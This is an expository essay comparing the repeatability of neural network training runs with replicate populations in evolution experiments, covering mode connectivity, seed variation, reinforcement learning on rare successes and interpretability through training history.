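| Feature of training | Expected effect on repeatability, compared with evolution |
|---|---|
| The gradient gives a slope for every weight at once | More repeatable from a given start |
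| One set of weights changes, without rivals | Mixed |
| Networks do not recombine | Little effect |
| Networks have far more weights than they need | More repeatable scores, less repeatable mechanisms |
| The objective stays the same | More repeatable |
| Starting weights are random | Less repeatable than in populations founded from one clone |
| Developers discard failed runs | More repeatable in whatever they test |

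### Slopes instead of mutations

Selection cannot favour a mutation until it occurs, and the citrate-eating bacteria took more than 30,000 generations to appear. Gradient descent calculates the slope for every weight at once, so every weight whose change would lower the loss starts to change on the first step. Training therefore has no equivalent of the chance order in which helpful mutations arise.

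The earlier landscape with two genes shows the effect. Genotype ab had a fitness of 1.00, Ab 1.10, aB 1.05 and AB 1.02. Gradient methods need a smooth surface, so let x and y be the extent to which mutations A and B are present, from 0 to 1. The formula

f = 1 + 0.10x + 0.05y − 0.13xy

gives the four original values at the corners of a square and blends them in between. Its slopes are

slope in x = 0.10 − 0.13y

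slope in y = 0.05 − 0.13x

Gradient ascent, the uphill version of gradient descent, changes x and y in proportion to these slopes. At (0, 0) both values rise, x twice as fast as y. Once x passes 0.385, the slope in y becomes negative. With small steps, y peaks at about 0.10 and returns to zero by the time x reaches 0.77. Then x continues to 1, and the run ends at Ab. Every run from (0, 0) does the same, whereas a third of the populations with rare mutations ended at aB.

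A run from (0.1, 0.8) starts with slopes of −0.004 and 0.037, moves towards lower x and higher y, and ends at aB. The line y = x + 0.385 separates the starting points that lead to aB from those that lead to Ab. If runs started at random points in the square, about 81 per cent would end at Ab and 19 per cent at aB. Two runs would then end at the same genotype 69 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the populations. Chance still affects the result, but through the starting point instead of the order of mutations.

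Real training also uses random batches, which could push a run across the line if it started nearby. The gradient does not help a run leave a lower peak. At aB the slope in x is −0.03, so gradient ascent stays there, just as selection does.

### One network, no rivals

A population can follow several routes at once, and competition between lineages is one reason large populations evolve repeatably. If a population contains both Ab and aB cells, the Ab cells will take over, growing from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 100 generations. A training run lacks this competition because it has only one set of weights. If it goes to aB, no Ab lineage can overtake it.

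Training avoids some of the accidents that eliminate helpful mutations in populations. A helpful change to one weight doesn't have to displace a helpful change to another, because a single gradient step makes both changes.

Recombination gives sexual populations a similar advantage by bringing helpful mutations together. Suppose that a fraction x of a large population carries A, a fraction y carries B, and mating mixes the two at random. The population's average fitness is then exactly the formula above. The change in x each generation is

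x(1 − x) × (0.10 − 0.13y) / f

Selection changes the frequency x of a variant A in proportion to the slope of log mean fitness in x multiplied by x(1 − x), which is zero when nobody carries A. Recombination can spread and combine existing variants, but only once a first copy exists. Gradient descent needs neither a first copy nor recombination, so the lack of recombination should make little difference to how repeatable training is. It also doesn't distinguish training from the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), whose bacteria do not recombine either.

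Developers can do something like recombination by hand. In an online discussion, *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, a defender of the analogy notes that if two copies of a model learn different tasks, adding both sets of weight changes to the original often gives a model that can do both tasks. This works for copies of one trained model, but averaging two networks that were trained separately from random weights usually fails.

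### Paths between solutions

A small example shows why averaging two networks' weights can fail. The first network outputs its input unchanged, using two hidden units that each pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. One unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, so it handles positive inputs. The other has incoming and outgoing weights of −1, so it handles negative inputs. The second network has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks perform the task perfectly, but their weights all average to zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

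The usual measure of this failure is the loss barrier, which *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) defines as

B = max over λ of { L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − [λL(θ₁) + (1 − λ)L(θ₂)] }

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, L is the loss, and λ runs from 0 to 1 along the straight line from θ₁ to θ₂. If the inputs in the example are 1 and −1 and the loss is the average squared error, the loss is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1. Reordering one network's units to match the other's removes the barrier. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, so two separate runs will almost never produce the same one.

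With spare units, the network can get around the barrier. Suppose the network has a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero. Changing its incoming weight has no effect on the output, so we can set it to match the first unit's. We can then gradually lower the first unit's outgoing weight from 1 to 0 while raising the third's from 0 to 1 at the same rate. The output stays correct throughout, and the first unit is now the spare one. A few such moves can put the units in any order.

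Large networks usually have far more units than they need, and researchers have found low-loss paths between many separately trained ones, a property called mode connectivity. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) credits the discovery to a 2018 study by Draxler and colleagues. Its experiments used small networks trained on addition modulo 97. A search found a path between two of these networks along which accuracy never fell below 99.85 per cent, and ten repetitions gave similar results. The paper conjectures that all the low-loss solutions to this problem form one connected region.

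These paths are generally curved. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a straight path usually requires either that the two networks shared the early part of their training or that the units of one be reordered to match the other. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) used reordering to join large image classifiers with no barrier, but the method did not work for narrow networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found that sufficiently wide networks could be averaged successfully without reordering, and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and Denton, 2024) found that barriers among three networks fell as width increased.

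Equivalent networks can also differ in the scale of their weights. In the example, multiplying a unit's incoming weight by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the output unchanged. But averaging the unit's old and new weights gives 50.5 and 0.505, whose product is about 25.5 instead of 1, and a larger factor makes the error larger. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this kind of rescaling to prove that the barrier on a straight line can be arbitrarily high. It suggests that researchers rarely see such barriers because stochastic gradient descent may reach only a small part of the possible solutions. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have further symmetries, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that accounting for them can reduce or remove the barrier.

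Sometimes not even a curved path connects two solutions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) shows that in narrow networks the zero-loss solutions can form separate regions, and that different versions of gradient descent can end in different regions.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) proves that if a network has enough spare weights, a low-loss path exists even between two solutions that rely on completely different mechanisms, so mode connectivity doesn't show that all runs find essentially the same solution. For example, a network wide enough to hold both solutions side by side can shift its output gradually from one to the other. The loss stays low because both solutions fit the training data, though they may give different outputs on all other inputs. The paper found simple curved paths between such networks but no straight ones, and conjectures that the lack of a straight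 path is a sign of different mechanisms.

A path is also only a possible route, because the gradient is zero where the loss is flat and so doesn't move a network along the path towards any particular solution. With extra weights, runs should therefore reach a low loss more consistently, because they are less likely to get stuck, but the mechanism behind that low loss should vary more between runs. Kwok and colleagues found that tiny disturbances early in training sent runs to distinct minima, and they checked for differences both before and after reordering the units.

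A defender of the analogy could reply that fitness landscapes also have thousands of directions. On the trimethoprim landscape, most simulated populations reached high fitness, but their peaks differed in most of the nine letters. The difference from neural networks is probably one of degree.

### A target that stays put

In ordinary pretraining, a network's loss on a given text depends only on its own weights, whereas an organism's fitness often depends on other organisms. The LTEE bacteria evolved to feed on each other's waste, and a virus evolved a new way to enter *E. coli* only after the bacteria had evolved too. Early accidents that change these other organisms also change what selection favours next, so replicate populations can end up adapting to different conditions. A fixed objective rules this out, so it should make training more repeatable, but only in what the objective measures,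 not in behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Defenders of the analogy point out that some networks do train against a moving target. In adversarial training, an attacker looks for inputs that fool the model, and the model learns to resist them. The discussion of evolution's predictive power compares this with antibiotic resistance. Robust models usually perform somewhat worse overall, and resistant bacteria tend to lose out to ordinary ones when there is no antibiotic. Natural environments keep changing, but Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, says that systems that learn by playing against themselves usually settle at a fixed point if the data and the range of possible models do not change.

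### Random weights and inherited organisms

The twelve LTEE populations began with the same working genome, which included an unused gene for a citrate transporter. A new network begins with random weights that do nothing useful and differ from one seed to the next. Replicate training runs should therefore vary more than replicate populations.

How much the random seed matters depends on which properties of the initial weights affect learning. Two random draws differ in every weight, but their averages are nearly identical. The average of 10,000 independent random weights has a hundredth of the standard deviation of a single weight. If early learning depends mainly on such averages, wide networks have almost the same start every time. The seed matters more if early learning depends on which particular unit happens to respond to a useful pattern.

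Random weights also carry no traces of earlier history. Whales have remnants of a pelvis because their ancestors walked, but a network trained from scratch has no ancestors. (A genome also differs from a set of weights because it builds an animal that then learns for itself.) Many runs, however, start from a trained model. Developers usually train a model on text first and then adapt it, so every adapted version inherits the same weights, which is much closer to founding populations from one clone. The straight low-loss paths between networks with a shared early history suggest that a common ancestor keeps later runs close together, much as close relatives tend to evolve in similar ways.

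### Runs that nobody releases

Developers often stop or discard a run that goes badly, so the models they release are more alike than the runs they start. Suppose that 70 per cent of runs produce a model that follows instructions well. Two runs chosen at random then match on this trait 58 per cent of the time. If developers discard nine in ten of the bad models, about 96 per cent of the released ones are good, and two released models match 92 per cent of the time. Discarding the bad models does not reduce variation in unrelated traits that nobody tests.

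Extinction has a similar effect on the living world, since we mostly see the lineages that survived. Hannun describes AI research itself as a kind of evolution, in which network designs and training methods carry over from one paper or piece of software to the next. Researchers who follow trends tend to refine existing models instead of exploring new ones. Different laboratories may produce similar models because they copied the same designs and methods.

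### Whether the comparison still predicts anything

Despite these many differences, the analogy's defender in the online discussion lists several ways in which it holds. A network may do badly on data unlike its training set, just as a species adapted to one niche may do badly elsewhere. A network that learns a second task often loses the ability to do the first, just as a species in a new environment loses structures it no longer needs.

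A critic replies that such parallels are easy to find after the fact. The critic thinks that anyone who knows a little about deep learning no longer needs the comparison, and that brains would be a better one because they have inspired actual features of neural networks. The critic also argues that the two processes favour different solutions. Training favours short chains of computation, whereas a single mutation can easily set off a very long chain of events in a developing body. The defender answers that researchers publish the designs that brains inspire but not the general facts that evolution suggests.

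The critic's point about different solutions is a good reason not to use what animals evolved to predict what a network will learn. It matters less for repeatability, because a strong bias towards any kind of solution makes outcomes repeat, whether or not evolution and gradient descent have the same bias.

### Waiting for rare behaviour

Reinforcement learning restores an important part of the analogy. Training cannot reward a behaviour until the model produces it, just as selection cannot favour a mutation until it occurs, and a rare behaviour may take a long time to appear. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that the standard methods learn only from answers the current model generates.

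Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what this means for GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same question. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The update then depends on each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

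If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38, so the update makes the correct answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, however close some of the answers were.

The wait for a success can be very long. In one typical set-up, each step uses 48 questions with 16 answers each, or 768 answers. If one answer in 10,000 succeeds, a success appears about once every 13 steps. If one in a billion succeeds, it takes about 1.3 million steps. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) mathematically derives a similar pattern, in which reward stays near zero for a long time, while the only signal comes from lucky guesses, and then rises quickly.

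The analogy is only partial, because although training has to wait for a success to appear, the gradient then gives a slope for every weight, so useful weight changes don't have to be found by chance. A single success can also make similar answers to other questions more likely, whereas a mutation benefits only the descendants of the cell in which it occurs.

### New abilities or amplified ones

If training can reinforce only what a model already does, it may be unable to add anything new. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly by testing models on problems whose answers a program can check. They give a model one or more attempts at each problem and count how many it solves at least once.

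A model's score on one attempt per problem measures how reliably it solves problems, while its score over hundreds of attempts measures how many it can solve at all, even if rarely. Training can raise the first score and lower the second. Suppose that a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and that after training it solves the first 80 per cent of the time and the second never. Its average score on one attempt rises from 5 to 40 per cent, but with 256 attempts at each problem it would almost certainly have solved both before training and now solves only one.

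Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, because on another test a base model produced at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had amplified existing abilities, whereas training on a stronger model's answers could add new ones.

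Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. Out of about 3,400 questions, one model solved 48 that its base model had never solved and failed to solve 175 that the base model had. Some of these differences are due to luck, because a solution that appears once in 4,000 attempts may not turn up in a given sample, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

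The best evidence for new abilities comes from problems that the base model cannot solve. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it before. Their base model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts, and training that rewarded only complete solutions did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for about 100 steps, rewarding programs for each test they passed. The model still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles, but this was enough for the original reward to work. After they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model made almost no progress for about 450 steps, then suddenly improved, and eventually it could solve every test puzzle within 128 attempts.

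The period of partial credit resembles potentiation in the citrate-eating bacteria, since it made a later success reachable without producing much success itself. But the researchers chose the intermediate reward because they knew what they wanted the model to learn, whereas no one guided the bacteria toward using citrate.

Other experiments help to explain why the results conflict. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The first stage of training covered arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never enabled a model to solve more of these in 128 attempts. It did enable models to solve more of the harder problems when the researchers trained them on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model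 could occasionally solve. Models also needed some early exposure to a new kind of story problem before reinforcement learning could help with it. It was enough for such problems to make up 1 per cent of the early data, but 0.1 per cent was too little.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether models that can do two operations separately can learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. Qu trained three small models to rotate a string of five digits and to add three to its first digit, but not to combine the two operations. Each model could do either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 combined problems in 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, two models still solved none, while the third solved 48 per cent on the first attempt. Before this training, the third model had already solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once. When Qu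 showed the other two models 100 worked examples of combined problems before reinforcement learning, they began to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially.

A model also needs a suitable strategy to choose. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, working backwards, or using either method at random. Each method suited one of two kinds of puzzle. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, models that knew one method levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent, while those that knew both reached at least 95 per cent because they learned which to use. The researchers saw no new strategies emerge. Cai and colleagues overcame this limit by supplying a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability in each of three rounds. The share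 of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

Studies of the models' internals have been less conclusive. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with a billion weights through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, but its internal signals of arithmetic mistakes hardly changed. The share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, but this is weak evidence against Yue and colleagues because it amounts to only three more problems out of 128. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that reinforcement learning seems to have built from scratch.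 One responds to the phrase that introduces a final answer, so some of these features may reflect a new way of presenting solutions rather than finding them.

The distinction between adding and amplifying is not always clear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new combined abilities by improving their component steps. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. A less than twofold improvement in each step thus makes a practically impossible solution fairly common. Most of the models in these experiments are also small by current standards, so the results do not set a limit on what longer training of larger models can add.

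Repeatability depends mostly on the expected number of successes in a run. If that number is in the hundreds, nearly every run will find the behaviour, and if it is one in a thousand, nearly none will. Between these extremes, whether a run finds the behaviour depends on chance. With an expected 0.7 successes, a run has about an even chance of having none (e⁻⁰·⁷ ≈ 0.5), so repeated runs would split roughly in half, just as roughly half of the LTEE populations became mutators.

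## What repeated training runs show

Researchers have trained some small networks hundreds of times, changing little except the random seed. As in the LTEE, how similar the runs are depends on what the researchers compare.

### Scores

Runs that differ only by seed usually end with nearly the same loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.0082 in the final loss of five language models with 300 million weights. In those runs, both the starting weights and the order of the data varied. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072. If the two sources of chance acted independently, their variances would add up, and varying both would give

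√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105

The measured figure is lower, which suggests that either source is enough to produce most of the variation. Five runs per condition are too few to be sure.

Average scores on standard tests are also close. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models, each with three billion weights, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tests. Scores on individual tests can vary much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights and finds large differences in accuracy on many tests, even among runs that saw the data in the same order. Averaging over many tests probably cancels out some of these differences.

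The seed also matters in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. According to *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the fine-tuning seed moved scores on a 1,000-question test about twice as much as choosing different questions would. Larger models can also vary more between runs than smaller ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google. After removing the noise from the limited number of test questions, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

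Among the fifty PolyPythias runs, van der Wal and colleagues found only two with unusual accuracy for their size. Both had 410 million weights, the largest size, and had sudden jumps in loss during training. Statistics of their weights began to look abnormal long before their scores fell. However, the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict reliably which runs would do badly.

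Models with the same accuracy can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa between runs was about 0.5 at the end of training. On a test with four equally common answers, two runs would agree on 25 per cent of the questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they choose the same answer to about 62 per cent.

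Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at five of the ten seeds at each size more closely. Instead of final answers, they compared the probabilities that two models p and q give to every possible next word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(word) × log [p(word) / q(word)]

The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If one model gives two words 50 per cent each and the other gives them 90 and 10 per cent, it is 0.74 bits.

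The models' predictions began almost identical, because an untrained model gives every word about the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256 they became more alike as the models learned how common each word is. From step 256 to about step 2,000 they rapidly grew apart, as each model began to use the surrounding text in its own way. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models were improving while they diverged.

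The models agreed most on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but they ended further apart on rare words than they began. Rare words contribute little to the average loss, so models can differ on them and still have very similar losses.

### Behaviour in new conditions

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* that models with matching scores can behave differently. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of a small added output layer and the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. Two copies gave the same answer on 93.1 per cent of these examples on average.

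The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This usually works on the training data, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The LTEE populations likewise differ more on other foods than on the glucose they evolved on.

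*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that the copies that relied on the shortcut also occupied a separate region of the loss surface from those that did not. Naomi Saphra, who worked on that discovery, considered whether the shortcut group was just learning more slowly. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra reports that some copies did move to the better group during training, but those well inside either group became more firmly part of it, so runs that share an ancestor do not always stay together.

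Later work found the same kind of split in networks trained from scratch. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true sequence had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while every false one met neither condition. A network could therefore classify them correctly by learning either rule. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of this kind.

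The researchers then tested the networks on sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Most networks fell into two groups, one for each rule, with few in between. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the seed. The split was partly due to chance, but the number of layers determined which rules a network could learn.

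It is less clear whether such splits disappear in larger models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs did well and others badly, with few in the middle. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump in ability when the probability of success had changed only a little.

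Zhao and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. Training many copies from scratch would have cost too much, so they replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights 80 times and trained each copy further. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When these questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some copies with half a billion weights scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion weights scored around or above that level.

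The larger copies still split in the same way when the data contained fewer test questions, so size alone does not appear to remove the split. A larger model seems to need less data to succeed reliably, so the split moves to skills that are rarer in its training data. The 80 copies also shared most of their weights, so runs from scratch might vary more.

Results from a still larger model are more reassuring. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On a harder version of MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs fell from 3.6 percentage points at step 20 to 0.4 at step 160. Final scores on following instructions and on truthfulness had standard deviations of 1.6 and 0.6 points.

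Still, three runs can easily miss a split in behavior. If one run in five behaved differently, all three would look normal about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). These tests also cover unfamiliar subjects, but unlike the doctor-and-lawyer sentences, they were not designed to separate two rules that fit the training data equally well. Traits that training does not directly target may vary more. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), measures of human-like reasoning biases varied somewhat more across three seeds than MMLU scores did, and some biases were nearly absent with one seed and strong with another.

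### Internal mechanisms

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) ran the same images through pairs of image classifiers trained from different random seeds. Separate runs order their units differently, so the researchers matched each unit in one network with a unit in the other and measured the correlation between their responses. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the correlation ranged from 0.79 in the most similar layer to 0.23 in the least similar.

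Agreement was strongest in the first layers, which typically detect simple features such as edges, and weakened in deeper ones. Nearly all of it appeared during the first epoch, or pass through the training data, well before accuracy stopped improving. Kapoor and colleagues infer that the agreement comes mainly from the statistics of the images and the design of the networks rather than the finished solution. When they showed the networks unusual images, the first layers still agreed closely, but the deeper layers agreed less as the images became less like the training data. This may help explain why runs with similar scores behave differently in new conditions.

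The result partly depends on the network's design. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, did not show the same unit-by-unit correspondence across seeds. They may still represent similar information but spread it differently among their units.

The paths networks take during training are also evidence of convergence. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations that differed in design, size, optimizer, settings and starting weights. They saved 151,407 checkpoints and recorded the probabilities each gave to every category for 50,000 training images. These predictions have 450,000 dimensions, but a three-dimensional map preserved 76 per cent of the structure in the distances between checkpoints.

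The networks took similar routes from uninformed predictions to correct ones, though not the most direct routes. Larger networks moved along them faster. Even networks first trained on random labels soon joined these routes. A network's architecture noticeably affected its route, while the optimizer and most other choices made little difference.

However, these paths describe what the networks predicted, not how they calculated it. Most of the networks also learned to classify nearly all the training images correctly, so their predictions on those images had to converge. On new images, the median error ranged from 9.6 per cent for one design to 39.7 per cent for another. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the task has few important dimensions, which would explain why such different networks follow similar paths. Mao and colleagues' result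 is therefore stronger evidence that the data constrain the order of learning than it is evidence that all the networks work alike.

In simple arithmetic tasks, researchers can compare how networks calculate their answers. Networks that learn modular addition often represent each number as a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. In the "clock" method, the network adds the angles of the two points. In the "pizza" method, it finds the midpoint between them and uses the midpoint's direction from the centre to work out the answer. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre itself and has no direction. A network using the pizza method therefore has to combine several circles.

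*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier finding that training settings could determine which of two methods a network learned, and that one network could contain both. But it argues that the different circuits all carry out the same abstract algorithm. Both descriptions can be correct, just as two populations can evolve different mutations in the same gene.

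Changing only the seed may matter less than changing the settings. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested networks trained on modular addition with several learning rules and five seeds for each. It scored each network on how little its confidence in the right answer depended on the difference between the two numbers being added. In earlier research, a clock network had scored 0.85 and a pizza network 0.17. The new networks all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, so they resembled the clock network.

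Networks can also learn the same features but encode them differently. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that improved steadily with networks that "grokked", meaning they fitted the training data first and learned to handle new examples only much later. Both groups learned the same features, but in one regime of steady training the researchers could compress a network to a 25th of its size, about five times more than they could compress a grokked one. The training recipe again differed between the two groups, so the result does not show how much changing only the seed would change the encoding.

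For language models, the evidence about internal structure is thinner. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped how the parts of a model with three million weights responded to different patterns in text. The maps for four random seeds looked very similar and developed in a similar way. However, the comparison is mostly visual and covers only very small models. Two models could also share this overall organisation but differ in details that affect how they handle unfamiliar text.

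### When runs separate

The seed has most of its influence very early in training. Kwok and colleagues could separate image classifiers by changing a single weight at the start, but the same disturbances had much less effect after 0.5 per cent of training. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar change after about 2,500 updates in one image classifier and between 100 and 500 in another. Tiny disturbances before that point led to networks that disagreed on many test images, while later ones made little difference. Large disturbances could still separate runs halfway through training. Pre-trained networks were far more stable than new ones, though Kwok and colleagues found that longer pre-training sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning.

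In the LTEE, the bacteria keep acquiring new mutations, and one that occurs after 30,000 generations can still change how a population evolves, as the mutation for citrate use did. But in ordinary training, a small accident late in the run has little effect. Late accidents are more likely to matter in reinforcement learning, where a model may train for a long time before its first success.

A shared starting point also matters less for neural networks than for populations. Giving language models the same starting weights hardly reduced the variation in their final loss, and the first layers of image classifiers came to resemble each other even when their starting weights were unrelated. A checkpoint from after the unstable early period of training is a better counterpart to a common ancestor than the starting weights are.

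Replicate training runs are otherwise much like replicate populations. In both cases, the replicates are most alike in what the process rewards, less alike in new conditions, and hardly alike at all in their exact make-up. Some differences are all-or-nothing in both. A bacterial population either has or has not evolved the ability to eat citrate, and most of the bracket networks followed one rule or the other.

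### Explaining a model by its history

Because early accidents can have lasting effects, Saphra argues that researchers cannot explain a model properly without studying how it developed. Most interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, examines only the finished model, an approach Saphra calls "interpretability creationism" in The Gradient. Structures in a finished model may be leftovers from early training or side effects of something else.

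Saphra's main example is the image-classifier units that favour one category. Researchers measure their selectivity with an index:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's highest average response to any one category, and b is its average response to all the others. A unit with average responses of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective. Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of one network by more than 2 per cent. In another, they could cut selectivity to two fifths of its usual level without losing accuracy, but removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent.

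In a later study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked how selective ResNet-50's neurons were for particular classes as the network learned to classify photographs. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers. Penalizing selectivity from the start made the trained networks significantly less accurate, but a penalty that began after five epochs made little difference.

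This supports Saphra's view that the selective units in those layers are vestigial, but it also shows that they once had a use. Someone who examined only the finished network might conclude that it would have been better off without them all along. Not all selective units are vestigial, since those in the last layers remained important throughout training.

The bracket networks may contain a leftover from earlier in training that affects behaviour. Some one-layer networks judged the new sequences only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They could not have been using this rule on familiar sequences, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues, who include Saphra, suspect that these networks learned the rule early and later suppressed it only on familiar data. Other one-layer networks seemed to use the same rule at one stage of training, and it survived only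 in networks trained without weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights and tends to remove unused parts.

Saphra also uses the variation between runs as a research tool. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if a structure and a behaviour occur together across many otherwise similar runs, they are probably linked. A single model cannot provide this kind of evidence.

Li and colleagues applied the method to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which earlier words or symbols it draws on. In some of the bracket networks, certain heads behaved differently at positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Networks whose heads did this on familiar data usually followed the nesting rule on new data, so the researchers could predict a network's behaviour before testing it.

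They then disabled the pattern by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Some networks followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but those with the more common kind of head followed it more often. The presence of that kind of head therefore predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though the head itself interfered with the rule. Accuracy on familiar sequences fell by an average of only 0.6 per cent, so the usual check, which disables a part and tests the network on familiar data, would have revealed almost nothing.

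### Large models trained once

Researchers can rarely use this method on the most capable models, because developers seldom repeat such expensive runs. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely let outsiders see intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one run of a large model is rarer still. *ReScraper* (2026) tests five seeds only at its smallest model size, which has 400 million weights, and describes this as common practice. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one larger set of ten language models with seven billion weights each, but its intermediate checkpoints are not public.

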